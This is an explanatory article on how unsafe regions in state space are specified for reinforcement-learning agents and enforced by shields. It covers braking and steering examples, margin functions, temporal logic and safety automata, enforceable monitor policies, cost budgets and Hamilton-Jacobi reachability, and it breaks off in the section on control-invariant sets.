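# Unsafe regions in state space: how they are specified for learning agents and enforced by shields

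## What is a state space, and why is physical location not enough to define danger?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns what to do by trying actions and receiving a numerical score for the results. The program can do harm before it has learned not to. Engineers who use it on real machinery therefore define an unsafe region, which is a set of conditions the program must never bring about. They also place a separate component, called a shield or safety filter, between the program and the machinery to check each action before it takes effect. The unsafe region usually covers much more than physical locations. It can include speeds, temperatures, the charge in a battery or the level in a tank.

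### Agents, states and rewards

The agent is the program that learns and makes decisions, and the environment is everything it acts on. At each time step, the agent observes the current state and chooses an action. One step later, it receives a reward, which is a single number, and finds itself in a new state. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and training aims to find the policy that collects the most reward over the long run. A Markov decision process describes this interaction mathematically, using a set of states, a set of actions and a function p(s′, r | s, a), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to the new state s′ and the reward r.

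In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook on reinforcement learning, a state must include every aspect of the past that makes a difference to the future. The state space is the set of all such states. This definition does not mention physical location. In the chapter's example of a vat of bacteria that produces a useful chemical, the state consists of temperature and other sensor readings, together with the ingredients in the vat.

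The chapter's smallest worked example is an office robot that collects empty drinks cans. Its state is its battery charge, which is either high or low. In both states it can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when the charge is low it can also go home and recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. Searching on a low charge may run the battery flat, in which case someone has to rescue the robot and the reward is −3. The robot moves around the office, but the problem does not include its position, and the only thing that can go wrong is a flat battery.

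The agent does not know the function p in advance, so it has to learn what its actions do by exploring, which means taking actions that do not look best on current evidence. A common method, epsilon-greedy, makes the agent act at random in a small fraction of steps (epsilon) and take the apparently best action in the rest.

### From obstacles in the room to regions of joint angles

Treating danger as a region in an abstract space comes from robot motion planning and predates most of this work. LaValle (2020), in *The Configuration Space*, credits the idea to Lagrangian mechanics and to the MIT computer scientist Tomas Lozano-Perez, and notes an earlier use by Udupa in collision avoidance. In *Spatial Planning*, Lozano-Perez represented an object by a single point whose coordinates are the object's position and orientation. Each obstacle then becomes the region of positions and orientations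 at which the object would overlap it, so the problem of moving the object through a cluttered room is reduced to moving a point around these regions.

*A Simple Motion-Planning Algorithm for General Robot Manipulators* (Lozano-Perez, 1987) applied this idea to robot arms. It defined a configuration as any set of parameters that fixes the position of every point on the moving object, and configuration space as the space of all configurations. An arm's joint angles meet this definition, but the position of its hand usually doesn't, because an arm can often reach the same spot with its elbow bent either way, and in one of those postures the elbow may hit an obstacle.

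Consider a robot arm with two links, a shoulder angle q₁ and an elbow angle q₂, and a post within its reach. If the shoulder stays still while the forearm swings, the forearm touches the post at one elbow angle and clears it at another, and every angle in between is forbidden. Repeating this after each two-degree turn of the shoulder gives a series of forbidden ranges. On a chart of q₁ against q₂, these ranges form a patch that looks nothing like a post. The chart's opposite edges join up, since 360 degrees is the same angle as zero, so the space is really the surface of a ring. Everything outside the patch is free space, and any path through it is a motion without collision.

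Two features of the method reappear in later work on unsafe regions. First, it rules out some safe positions to avoid allowing collisions. Each strip of the chart covers a range of shoulder angles, and the algorithm forbids an elbow angle if it would cause a collision anywhere in that range. Second, storage and computing time grow rapidly with the number of joints, which Lozano-Perez named as a drawback of his approach. At two degrees per step, a shoulder that turns full circle needs 180 strips, and adding another such joint before the last one raises the number to 180 × 180, or 32,400.

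### The same place, at two speeds

A configuration records where the parts of a system are but not how they are moving. This omission matters little for an arm that moves slowly among fixed obstacles, but it is serious for any system with significant momentum.

A car is heading straight for a wall 20 metres away, and its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second every second. At 10 m/s (36 km/h), it needs 10 metres to stop, so it can stop halfway to the wall. At 20 m/s, it needs 40 metres, and even if the driver immediately brakes as hard as possible, the car hits the wall at about 14 m/s (50 km/h). The car's position is the same in both cases, but only the slower state is safe. Doubling the speed quadruples the stopping distance, which grows with the square of the speed. LaValle shows the same relationship for a simple moving particle in *The region of inevitable collision*.

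Widening the forbidden strip does not fix a rule based on location alone. A 40-metre strip would protect a car at 20 m/s but not one at 30 m/s, which needs 90 metres. It would also forbid harmless behaviour, such as parking near the wall or driving away from it at speed. A designer who uses only position has to assume some worst speed and apply it to every car, including stationary ones. By the textbook definition, a state includes everything that makes a difference to what happens next, so distance to the wall is not enough. Distance and speed together are enough, at least in this simple case, and the dangerous states form a region of the plane with distance on one axis and speed on the other.

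Other dangers don't depend on an obstacle or on anything moving. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, give the example of a data centre's cooling system, which must keep temperatures and pressures below set limits at all times. They call these measurable quantities safety signals, and a state is acceptable when every signal is at or below its limit. The rate of change matters here, as momentum does for a moving object. A room one degree below its limit and warming fast is in a worse state than one at the same temperature and cooling, so Dalal and colleagues ask for some slack in the limits.

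LaValle's textbook gives the example of the X-33, a reusable spacecraft designed by NASA and Lockheed Martin, in the section *Additional constraints on phase variables*. During re-entry, the craft had to stay within a narrow region of its state space because the wrong combination of state variables could make it overheat or vibrate uncontrollably, even with no obstacles nearby. A more familiar example is a double-decker bus tipping over in a turn. Robots that work near people need rules about both location and other parts of the state. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks*, by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), a robot had to deliver a cup of water while keeping the cup upright and avoiding a person who was reaching across the table.

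In the video game *Seaquest*, the player steers a submarine that rescues divers and must surface before its oxygen runs out. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the danger with two variables, oxygen and depth, and one rule, that oxygen must never reach zero. Depth is a kind of location, but no depth is dangerous in itself. Suppose the submarine is 10 units down, rises one unit per step and has 15 units of oxygen left. It surfaces with 5 units to spare if it uses one unit per step, but runs out on the way up if it uses two. The paper's modified game varies the rate of oxygen loss, and faster loss makes some previously safe combinations of depth and oxygen unsafe. The boundary of the unsafe region therefore depends on how the environment behaves as well as on depth and oxygen, so a designer who assumes the wrong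 rate will misplace it.

### Safe exploration

Exploration is hazardous for a learning agent in any of these systems because the agent takes actions whose consequences it does not understand well. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016), a survey of ways in which machine learning systems might cause accidents, describes this as the problem of safe exploration. A bad action in a video game can do only limited harm, but outside the game it can destroy the agent or leave it in a state that it cannot get out of. Epsilon-greedy exploration ignores this danger, as do methods that treat everything untried as promising. Amodei and colleagues suspected that more sophisticated exploration methods could do greater harm, because a bad plan followed consistently may be more insidious than a few random actions.

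Engineers often rely on a hard-coded override. For instance, a robot helicopter that comes too close to the ground ignores its policy and spins up its rotors. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them beforehand. Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could list every possible failure for an agent that runs a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation.

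"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" reviews several more general remedies, including bounded exploration. If designers know that part of the state space is safe, and that even the worst action within it does limited or recoverable harm, they can let the agent act freely there. For example, a quadcopter can explore when it is far enough from the ground that a human or another policy has time to rescue it. With a model of the environment, a program can also predict whether an action would carry the agent out of the safe part. A related proposal permits only actions from which a trusted policy could recover, so the quadcopter may dive as long as that policy can still pull it out.

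As with the car, whether a quadcopter is safe depends on its velocity as well as its position. A quadcopter hovering at 20 metres has plenty of room. If it is falling past 20 metres at 20 m/s and its rotors can slow the fall by only 5 m/s², it needs 40 metres to stop and will crash. Bounded exploration therefore requires bounds on the whole state, not just a minimum altitude.

Some restriction of this kind seems necessary if the agent is to survive in a dangerous environment. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) presents what it describes as a fundamental negative result for the field. An agent guaranteed to eventually approach the best possible behaviour in any environment has to keep trying things, and if destruction always remains within reach, it ends up destroyed or incapacitated. Few practical systems come with such a strong guarantee,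 but the result does show that no amount of exploration can make an agent both optimal and safe in every environment.

### Why a penalty is not enough

Dalal and colleagues argue that an agent given a large negative reward for entering the region must still enter it to learn to stay out, and must do so often enough for the penalty to affect its estimates of earlier actions. Until then, its policy is more or less random and offers no protection.

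An agent that learns only from crashes can be slow to discover which decision made them unavoidable. Suppose an untrained agent drives a car towards a wall at 20 m/s and makes a decision every quarter of a second, or every 5 metres. Its last chance to brake in time comes 40 metres from the wall, eight decisions before the impact. In the simplest learning methods, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the value of the best action available in the next state. The first crash therefore lowers the value of only the final decision. The second may lower the value of the one before it, and so on, so the agent must crash at least eight times before it learns that not braking at 40 metres is bad. In practice it will crash more often, because a state has a low value only when every action in it does. The agent also has to brake at 35 metres and hit the wall to find out that braking there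 is too late. Methods that replay stored experience need fewer crashes, but they still need at least one.

An agent may still take a penalized risk if doing so earns more reward overall. Take the can-collecting robot, with some invented numbers. Suppose a search on high charge leaves the charge low half the time, and a search on low charge flattens the battery one time in ten. Searching brings in two cans per step and waiting brings in half a can. A robot that always searches then averages a reward of about 1.58 per step, after the penalties for its rescues, while one that recharges whenever its charge is low averages 1.33. The best policy under this reward therefore strands the robot about once in every twelve steps, even if the robot learns perfectly. Recharging would be better if the penalty were larger than 6. Designers can raise the penalty, but they have to know how far, and an epsilon-greedy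 robot will still sometimes search on a low battery for as long as it explores.

Letting the agent crash in a simulator, where crashes do no harm, is a good answer to part of this. Amodei and colleagues recommended exploring in simulation as much as possible, but expected that some real-world exploration would still be necessary because simulators cannot perfectly capture many complex situations. The agent then meets those situations in the real world without having learned from crashing in them.

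An agent does not know at the start what is dangerous, and it cannot safely find out for itself. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, hold that an agent needs outside knowledge to explore without ever visiting an undesirable state. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) describes the simplest case, in which the agent knows the exact safety constraint from the beginning, but cautions that such full knowledge may not be available in practice.

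A designer must define the unsafe region in terms of quantities that the system can measure, and must include states like that of the fast car, which has not yet hit anything. A separate mechanism must then keep the agent out of that region from its first action, without relying on what the agent has learned. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows both steps in a grid world with a slippery floor beside lava. The designer specifies that the agent must not reach the lava. Software then uses a model of the grid to compute how risky each move is in each state, and at every step of training it removes the moves that exceed a chosen level of risk from the agent's options.

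## How is an unsafe region written down?

A designer has to describe the failure set, the states that are unacceptable in themselves, in a form that a program can check at every step. A list of states is enough for the simplest problems. Inequalities can describe infinitely many states. Temporal logic, a notation for rules about sequences of events, can also describe dangers that depend on what happened earlier.

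### Lists and inequalities

On a small grid with three squares of lava, the failure set K can be written as a list, such as K = {(3,4), (3,5), (4,4)}, and the program only has to check whether the agent's square is on it. Lists grow quickly when a state has several parts. If a robot on a 9 × 9 grid also has ten levels of battery charge, there are 810 states, and the rule that the battery must not go flat takes 81 entries, one for each square. A list cannot cover a quantity that varies continuously, such as temperature.

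An inequality copes with both. If a server room must not get hotter than 30 °C, the failure set is every state s whose temperature T(s) is above 30. The same set can be described with a margin function l(s), which is negative exactly inside the failure set:

K = {s : l(s) < 0}, where l(s) = 30 − T(s).

The margin is 2 at 28 degrees, −1 at 31 degrees, and 0 at 30 degrees, which is still acceptable.

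Margin functions are easy to combine. Suppose a robot carrying a cup of water must not tilt it by more than 20 degrees and must stay at least 0.3 metres from people. For a tilt of θ degrees and a distance of d metres, the two margins are (20 − θ)/20 and (d − 0.3)/0.3, and the combined margin is the smaller of the two. With a tilt of 15 degrees and a person 0.6 metres away, it is 0.25. With a tilt of 5 degrees and a person 0.24 metres away, it is −0.2, so the state is a failure. If meeting either of two conditions is enough, the designer takes the larger margin instead. This would apply if the robot may tilt the cup freely once it is empty. Only the sign of the combined margin matters for defining the failure set, but its size can also show how much room is left. Each margin here is a fraction of its limit so that degrees and metres can be compared.

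A state can have a positive margin and still be unsafe. If the margin is the distance to the wall, the car has a margin of 20 when it is 20 metres away and travelling at 20 m/s, but it cannot stop in time. Its state is outside the failure set but inside the unsafe set, which contains the failure set and every other state from which no choice of actions is sure to avoid failure. Designers usually write down only the failure set and use a program to compute the rest of the unsafe set from a model.

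The failure set can also change while the agent is running. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, consider a robot that can see obstacles only when they are close, so nobody knows beforehand which ones it will meet. The designer writes a separate rule for each possible obstacle, and the robot must obey the rules for all the obstacles it has found so far. Twenty rules are therefore enough to cover the more than a million possible combinations of twenty obstacles. In terms of margins, each new obstacle adds one more term to the minimum.

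### Labels and temporal logic

Rules are easier to read and check when they refer to named conditions instead of raw measurements. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a labelling function, which maps each state to the set of named conditions that hold in it. With the two conditions "full" and "tilted", a cup has four possible labels: neither, full only, tilted only, or both. The failure set is every state whose label satisfies "full and tilted". Labels add little to what minimums and maximums of margins can express, but they turn a run of the system into a sequence of labels, called a trace, and a logic can then state rules about the whole sequence.

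The usual choice is linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds a few operators to the ordinary "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬). Gp means that p holds at every step from now on, Xp means that p holds at the next step, and Fp means that p holds now or at some later step. p U q means that q holds now or at some later step, and that p holds at every step until then.

Alshiekh and colleagues use the formula G(r ∨ Xg) as an example. If r means "the gate is shut" and g means "the warning light is on", the formula requires that at every step either the gate is shut or the light is on one step later. Suppose the gate is shut at step 1, open with the light off at step 2, open with the light on at step 3, and shut with the light off at step 4. The open gate at step 2 is allowed because the light is on at step 3. But the gate is still open at step 3 and the light is off at step 4, so the trace breaks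 the rule.

Every region in the earlier sense can be written as a formula of the simplest type. "Never enter K" is G¬k, where k labels the states in K. Alshiekh and colleagues call such rules invariance properties and contrast them with rules that span several steps, such as a rule that a valve must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens. The rule that a robot must keep its gripper closed until the cup is on the table uses "until" and is written closed U on_table.

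### How a rule about history becomes a region

In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' experiments, a robot moves around a 9 × 9 grid that contains four bombs, and it must not stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. If b means "the robot is on a bomb", this rule can be written as

G¬(b ∧ Xb ∧ XXb),

so that b never holds three steps in a row.

A rule that lets the robot stay on a bomb square for two steps but not a third cannot be written as a set of unsafe squares, because the square is the same at every step. For this rule, the state must also include how long the robot has been on a bomb.

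The remedy is to add a counter n to the state. Whenever the robot's new square has a bomb, n goes up by one, and whenever it does not, n returns to zero. If n ever reaches 3, it stays there for good, because leaving the bomb afterwards does not undo the violation. The state is now a pair (x, n) of a square and a count, and the failure set is

K = {(x, n) : n = 3}.

This is a region like any other. There are 81 × 4 = 324 pairs, but most can't occur while the robot obeys the rule, because the count is zero on every square without a bomb. Ignoring walls, there is one acceptable pair for each of the 77 ordinary squares and two for each of the four bombs, or 85 in all.

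The counter is a small example of a safety automaton, a machine with a finite number of states that reads the trace one label at a time. It has four states, numbered 0 to 3, and starts in state 0. From states 0, 1 and 2, reading "bomb" moves the machine up one state, and reading "no bomb" returns it to state 0. State 3 means that the robot has broken the rule, and the machine stays there whatever it reads next. If the robot spends two steps on a bomb, one step off it and three more on it, the machine passes through states 1, 2, 0, 1, 2 and 3. The definition in Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, likewise requires that no safety automaton can move from a violation back to an acceptable state.

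The choice of labels affects what the rule means. Because every bomb has the same label, b, stepping from one bomb onto a neighbouring one continues the count. If the designer wanted the count to restart, each bomb would need its own label.

Goodall and Belardinelli give the general construction, which they call a product. Its states are all pairs (s, q) of an environment state s and an automaton state q. An action moves s with the same probabilities as before, and the automaton then reads the label of the new state and updates q. Every pair in which q marks a violation is labelled "unsafe". The probability that a policy obeys the original rule is then one minus the probability that it reaches an unsafe pair, so a rule about histories can be treated as a region to avoid. Designers do not have to draw the automaton by hand. Algorithms can check whether an LTL formula is a safety specification,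 meaning that every violation can be recognised after finitely many steps, and build the automaton if it is.

The learner may also need to observe the automaton's state. Suppose the robot gains something from spending exactly two steps on a bomb. If its policy depends only on the square, the robot cannot reliably stay for one more step and then leave, because the policy's input is the same both times. It can do so if the policy also takes the automaton's state as input.

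Many rules need even less memory than this one. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) describes a rule that forbids a program from sending any message after it reads a file. An automaton needs only two states for this rule, "no file read yet" and "file read". Other rules need unlimited memory. Schneider's example is that a variable must always equal the sum of its earlier values, because that sum can grow forever. He did not expect practical security rules to need much storage, and a counter, a timer or a few yes-or-no facts will cover most of the rules in the shield literature.

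### Abstractions

Adding memory enlarges a state space that is often already too large, so a shield's designers work with an abstraction. It consists of a map f from the detailed states S to a small set of labels L, and a coarse transition model T. For each label and action, T lists the labels that may come next, but not their probabilities.

An abstraction is sound if the coarse model allows everything that the real system can do:

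if action a can take the real system from s to s′, then T must contain (f(s), a, f(s′)).

Alshiekh and colleagues state the condition for a slightly richer kind of model, an automaton that reads labels and actions and can have its own memory. Every run that the real environment can produce must keep this automaton within its permitted states. The model may allow transitions that never happen in reality, though this makes the shield more restrictive than it needs to be. If the model leaves out a transition that does happen, the shield can let the agent reach a failure that its calculations had ruled out.

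The server room can again serve as an example, with three labels: cool (below 25 degrees), warm (25 to 30) and hot (above 30, which is the failure set). In this example, the temperature rises by at most two degrees per step when the cooling is off and falls by at most two when it is on. With the cooling off, a cool room can stay cool or become warm, but it cannot become hot, because the warm band is five degrees wide. A warm room can stay warm or become hot. A program that has only these labels must therefore keep the cooling on throughout the warm band, even at 26 degrees, where one step without cooling would do no harm. Splitting the band at 28 degrees lets the program turn the cooling off in the lower part, since a room at or below 28 cannot pass 30 in one step. The model is unsound if the temperature can rise by six degrees in a step on a summer afternoon, because a room at 24.5 degrees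 could then go straight from cool to hot, which T excludes.

Each label must also cover only failure states or only acceptable ones. If one label covered 28 to 32 degrees, the program could not distinguish an acceptable room from an overheated one and would have to treat the whole range as a failure.

For systems with continuous states, Corsi and colleagues lay a uniform grid over both the states and the actions and work out conservatively which cells can follow which. This is systematic, but the computation required grows rapidly with the number of variables, as it does with the number of joints in a robot arm.

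Designers can often make the description of an unsafe region much simpler by leaving out variables the shield doesn't need. In a driving experiment by Alshiekh and colleagues, a simulated car circled a block in a world of 480 × 480 pixels. The learner received the car's two position coordinates and the sine and cosine of its heading. The shield's input recorded only which side of the car, if any, was within 60 pixels of a wall. In their experiment with *Seaquest*, the learner received images of the whole screen, but the shield used only the submarine's depth, its oxygen and the number of divers it had picked up, because enemies and scenery don't affect whether the submarine runs out of air.

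A variable is irrelevant if changing it affects neither which states are failures nor which labels can come next. A designer can drop such a variable without loss, however many values it has, and Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the work of computing a shield does not depend on it. A designer may also drop a relevant variable, as long as T allows for its worst value. For example, the heat in a server room depends on the machines' workload. If the abstraction ignores workload, T must include every temperature change that could occur at full load, and the shield will run the cooling more than necessary when the workload is light.

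### Safety and liveness

Some requirements, such as "never spend three steps in a row on a bomb", can be turned into a forbidden region, but others, such as "eventually reach the exit", cannot. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) made this difference precise. It treated a requirement P as the set of infinite runs that satisfy it.

P is a safety requirement if every run σ outside P has a point of no return. After some finite number of steps i, the run has gone wrong in a way that no continuation β can repair:

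if σ ∉ P, then there is an i such that σᵢβ ∉ P for every β,

where σᵢ is the first i steps of σ. In the bomb rule, this point is the third consecutive step on a bomb. It is because such a point always exists that an automaton can detect every violation.

P is a liveness requirement if every finite run α has some continuation β such that αβ ∈ P. For example, a robot required to reach the exit may go a million steps without reaching it and still reach it on the next, so an observer can never conclude that it has violated the requirement. Adding a deadline, as in "reach the exit within 100 steps", makes this a safety requirement, because an observer can recognise a violation at step 100.

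Alpern and Schneider proved that every requirement P is the combination of a safety requirement and a liveness requirement. They take the strictest safety requirement that allows every run P allows. They then add a second requirement that excludes only the runs that the first allows but P does not, and show that it is always a liveness requirement. For the rule "closed U on_table", the safety requirement is that the gripper never opens before the cup is on the table. This still allows runs in which the robot holds the cup for ever, which the original rule excludes. The liveness requirement excludes exactly those runs.

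A forbidden region can enforce only the safety half of such a rule. A robot that never moves satisfies the bomb rule unless it starts on a bomb, and one that keeps holding the cup forever never spills it. In reinforcement learning, the incentive to finish the task usually comes from the reward.

### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider later studied the same boundary in computer security. He considered monitors that watch a program step by step and halt it when it is about to break a rule, as firewalls and most operating system protections do. Such a monitor has access only to what the program has done so far, not to what it would do next or might have done instead. It therefore cannot enforce a rule that compares different possible runs, such as a rule that nobody may infer a secret from a program's output, because that depends on what the output would have been if the secret had been different.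 It cannot let a run break the rule temporarily, because the program might stop before later steps correct the violation. It must also reject every bad run after finitely many steps. Schneider showed that only safety specifications meet all these conditions, so such a monitor can enforce nothing else.

It cannot enforce every safety specification, either. Schneider gives the exception of a rule that no user may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. This is a safety specification because any violation is recognisable at a definite moment, but halting the program cannot prevent the violation, since time keeps passing. The same rule with a limit in program steps instead of seconds is enforceable, because a halted program takes no more steps.

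Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), turned this exception into a general test by separating the events a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. One of their examples forbids any login for three time units after a failure. The monitor cannot prevent the failure or the passage of time, but it can block a login, and only a login can break the rule. Another example requires every request to be followed by a delivery within three time units. A tick of the clock breaks this rule, and the monitor cannot prevent the tick, so a monitor that can only halt the system cannot enforce the rule. Roughly, a safety specification is enforceable in this way when every violation comes from an event the monitor controls.

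A monitor can observe but not block many of the events around a physical agent, such as a room warming up or a quadcopter falling. Halting the quadcopter's program in mid-air would cause the crash that the monitor was meant to prevent. A shield for such a system has to act early enough to change the outcome, and it has to be able to replace an action with a better one.

Schneider saw no material difference between halting a program and replacing a bad step with an acceptable one. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), showed that monitors can enforce more policies if they can hold actions back and release them later. One of their examples is a rule that any program that does anything must eventually perform an audit, which is a liveness requirement that a halting monitor cannot enforce. An edit automaton, their name for a monitor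 that can suppress and insert actions, can intercept each action while the program continues as if it had taken effect. If the audit happens, the monitor releases everything it has held back. If it never happens, none of the actions reaches the outside world, and doing nothing complies with the rule.

This works for what Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties. An infinite run satisfies such a property exactly when there are infinitely many points at which the run so far satisfies it. The monitor waits for the next such point and then releases the actions it is holding. Every safety property is a renewal property, as are some but not all liveness properties. For example, the rule that every open file must eventually be closed is not a renewal property. A program can obey it by always opening a new file before closing the previous one, but after the first step some file is always open.

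Ligatti and colleagues also describe the method's limits. A monitor cannot hold back an email and still receive the reply, and it cannot delay an action whose effect depends on when it happens. Nearly all commands to motors, brakes and valves depend on timing in this way, since braking ten seconds late does not have the same effect as braking on time. The extra power of holding actions back is therefore of little use for physical agents, and work on shielding has mostly kept to safety specifications.

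### Budgets on expected cost

A different way to state a limit, and according to Goodall and Belardinelli the most common one in safe reinforcement learning, is the constrained Markov decision process. Each step has a cost as well as a reward, and the agent must find the policy with the highest expected total reward among those whose expected total cost is at most some budget d:

maximise E[r₁ + r₂ + …] subject to E[c₁ + c₂ + …] ≤ d.

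Here E is the average over all runs the policy might produce. Goodall and Belardinelli consider a limit on this average inappropriate for many highly safety-critical uses, because it does not guarantee that a terrible event never happens.

Suppose a delivery robot may do an average of at most 10 units of damage per trip. Under one policy, it only scrapes a door frame, doing 12 units of damage on every trip. Under another, it does no damage on 999 trips out of 1,000, but on the remaining trip it knocks someone down a flight of stairs, which the designer counts as 8,000 units. The limit rules out the first policy, which averages 12 units, and allows the second, which averages 8 but injures about 100 people over 100,000 trips.

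The budget does give some protection. When costs cannot be negative, an average of at most 10 means that no more than one run in 800 can cost 8,000 or more. The designer could lower that rate by raising the cost of an injury or cutting the budget, but only a budget of zero brings it to zero. If the only cost is 1 unit for entering the failure set, a zero budget requires the probability of entering it to be zero, so the constraint becomes a forbidden region. If the budget is small but positive and the cost can occur at most once per run, the budget is the permitted probability of failure. Goodall and Belardinelli define their problem in terms of such a probability, and require the agent to obey the rule with probability at least 1 − ε for some small ε that the user chooses.

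Many versions of the method also discount later steps, which weakens the limit on anything that happens late in a run. If each step counts for 1 per cent less than the one before, a disaster at step 500 counts for less than a hundredth of what it would at the start.

A budget suits harms that are tolerable in small amounts and matter because they add up, such as gearbox wear or energy use. Even then, a designer may want to limit every run and not just the average. A forbidden region can do this if the state includes w, the total cost so far. For a limit of 20 units, the failure set is K = {(s, w) : w > 20}. The total works like the counter in the bomb rule, except that it adds up costs instead of steps.

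## Why must the agent be stopped before it reaches the forbidden region?

A filter has to keep the agent out of the whole unsafe set, not just the failure set, because some states that break no rule already lead inevitably to failure. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes this as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control. The filter's designers therefore have to find where the unsafe set begins.

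### The boundary for a braking car

For the car and the wall, a little algebra gives the boundary. Let d be the distance to the wall, v the speed towards it and b the strongest deceleration the brakes can produce. A car braking at b stops after v/b seconds. Its average speed in that time is v/2, so it travels v²/(2b). The car is safe if that distance is no greater than d:

v² ≤ 2bd.

With b = 5 m/s², the highest safe speed is about 14.1 m/s at 20 metres from the wall and about 7.1 m/s at 5 metres. The failure set contains only the states with d < 0, in which the car has gone through the face of the wall. The unsafe set also contains every state in which the car is approaching the wall with v² > 2bd. A car driving away from the wall is safe at any distance.

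Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, derive the same curve for b = 1. The boundary depends on the brakes as well as the position of the wall. If rain halves b to 2.5, the highest safe speed at 20 metres falls from 14.1 to 10 m/s, although the failure set has not changed.

### Computing the unsafe set by reachability

Few systems have such a simple formula. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a general method that computes the unsafe set from the failure set and a model of the system. It gives each state a value V(s), which is the smallest margin that will ever occur from s onwards if the agent acts as safely as it can. For a system that moves in discrete steps, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, write the condition on V as

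V(s) = min{ l(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }.

Here l(s) is the margin, which is negative inside the failure set, and f(s, a) is the model's prediction of the state that follows s if the agent takes action a. V(f(s, a)) is the smallest margin from the next step onwards, and the maximum means that the agent picks the action that makes this as large as possible. The minimum takes the smaller of the current margin and that future margin. In ordinary reinforcement learning the corresponding equation adds up rewards, so many good steps can make up for a bad one. Here, because of the minimum, a single failure makes the value negative however well things go afterwards. The unsafe set contains every state with V(s) < 0.

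Suppose the car's margin is its distance d from the wall, and the driver chooses a new action once a second. When the car is approaching the wall at speed v, the value of its state is V = d − v²/(2b), which is how far from the wall it would stop under full braking. At 20 metres and 12 m/s, with b = 5, V is 20 − 14.4 = 5.6. The equation gives the same number. One second of full braking takes the car to 10.5 metres and 7 m/s, where V is 10.5 − 4.9 = 5.6, and the smaller of 20 and 5.6 is 5.6. One second of coasting takes it to 8 metres at 12 m/s, where V is 8 − 14.4 = −6.4. The car is therefore safe now, but coasting for the next second is an unsafe action.

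A program that doesn't know the formula can find V by starting with V = l and repeatedly applying the right-hand side of the equation. For a car at 20 metres and 20 m/s, the starting value is 20. After one round it is 2.5, because the car can be at most 2.5 metres from the wall a second later. After two rounds it is −10, then −17.5, and finally −20, where it settles. (A negative distance is how far past the wall the car would be if the wall were not there.) The value first becomes negative in the second round, so a check that covered only one step would wrongly classify this state as safe.

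The starting point matters because the equation can have other solutions. If no margin is lower than −100, for example, V = −100 in every state satisfies it too. When they train a neural network to approximate V, Nakamura and colleagues use a version with only one solution:

V(s) = (1 − γ) l(s) + γ min{ l(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) },

where γ is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1.

The same calculation gives a backup policy, since the safest action in any state is the one with the largest V(f(s, a)). For the car, that action is always full braking.

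Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, present the continuous-time form of the method, in which a partial differential equation takes the place of the step-by-step one. Their version also covers disturbances such as wind, by treating the problem as a game between two players. The first player controls the system and tries to avoid the failure set, and the second chooses the disturbance and tries to bring failure about. In discrete steps, the term for the future becomes

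max over a of min over w of V(f(s, a, w)),

where w is the disturbance. The second player can respond to the first player's current choice, so the result holds for the worst disturbance the model allows. Suppose that the car's brakes may deliver anything from 4 to 5 m/s². At 20 metres and 13 m/s, the car needs 16.9 metres to stop with the best brakes and 21.1 with the worst, so the state belongs to the unsafe set. When the method is applied to two aircraft, the controller flies one of them and treats the other as the disturbance.

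Bansal and colleagues also distinguish two sets of states: those from which the system can be in the failure set at the end of a period, and those from which it can enter the failure set at any time during the period. Ensuring safety requires the second, larger set, because a calculation that considers only the end would miss a violation such as two aircraft passing too close and then separating.

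### A car that can only steer

Nakamura and colleagues tested their method on a simulated car that drives at a constant 1 m/s. Its state consists of two position coordinates and a heading, and every 0.05 seconds it chooses to go straight or to turn left or right at 1.25 radians per second. The car must stay out of a disc of radius 0.5 metres. Heading does not affect whether the car is inside the disc, so the failure set is the same disc at every heading, which forms a cylinder in the three-dimensional state space.

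The unsafe set does depend on heading. At full lock, the car drives in a circle with a radius of 1/1.25 = 0.8 metres. If it is heading straight for the centre of the disc from a distance D and turns left, the centre of its turning circle is 0.8 metres to its left. The car misses the disc only if the two centres are at least 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 metres apart. By Pythagoras,

D² + 0.8² ≥ 1.3², so D must be at least about 1.02 metres.

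A car 0.9 metres from the centre of the forbidden disc and heading straight for it will hit the disc whatever it does, even though it is 0.4 metres from the edge. A car at the same spot facing the other way is safe. On a map drawn for one heading, the unsafe set is the disc plus a pointed cap on the side from which the car approaches, and the cap moves round the disc as the heading changes. A rule based on position alone would have to cover the cap at every heading, so it would forbid a disc of radius 1.02 metres, with about four times the area of the original.

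### Control-invariant sets and the cost of grids

A filter can work without the exact boundary, but it needs a control-invariant set. This is a set of acceptable states in which some available action always keeps the system inside the set. Hobbs and colleagues call the largest such set the viability kernel, and it contains every state outside the unsafe set.

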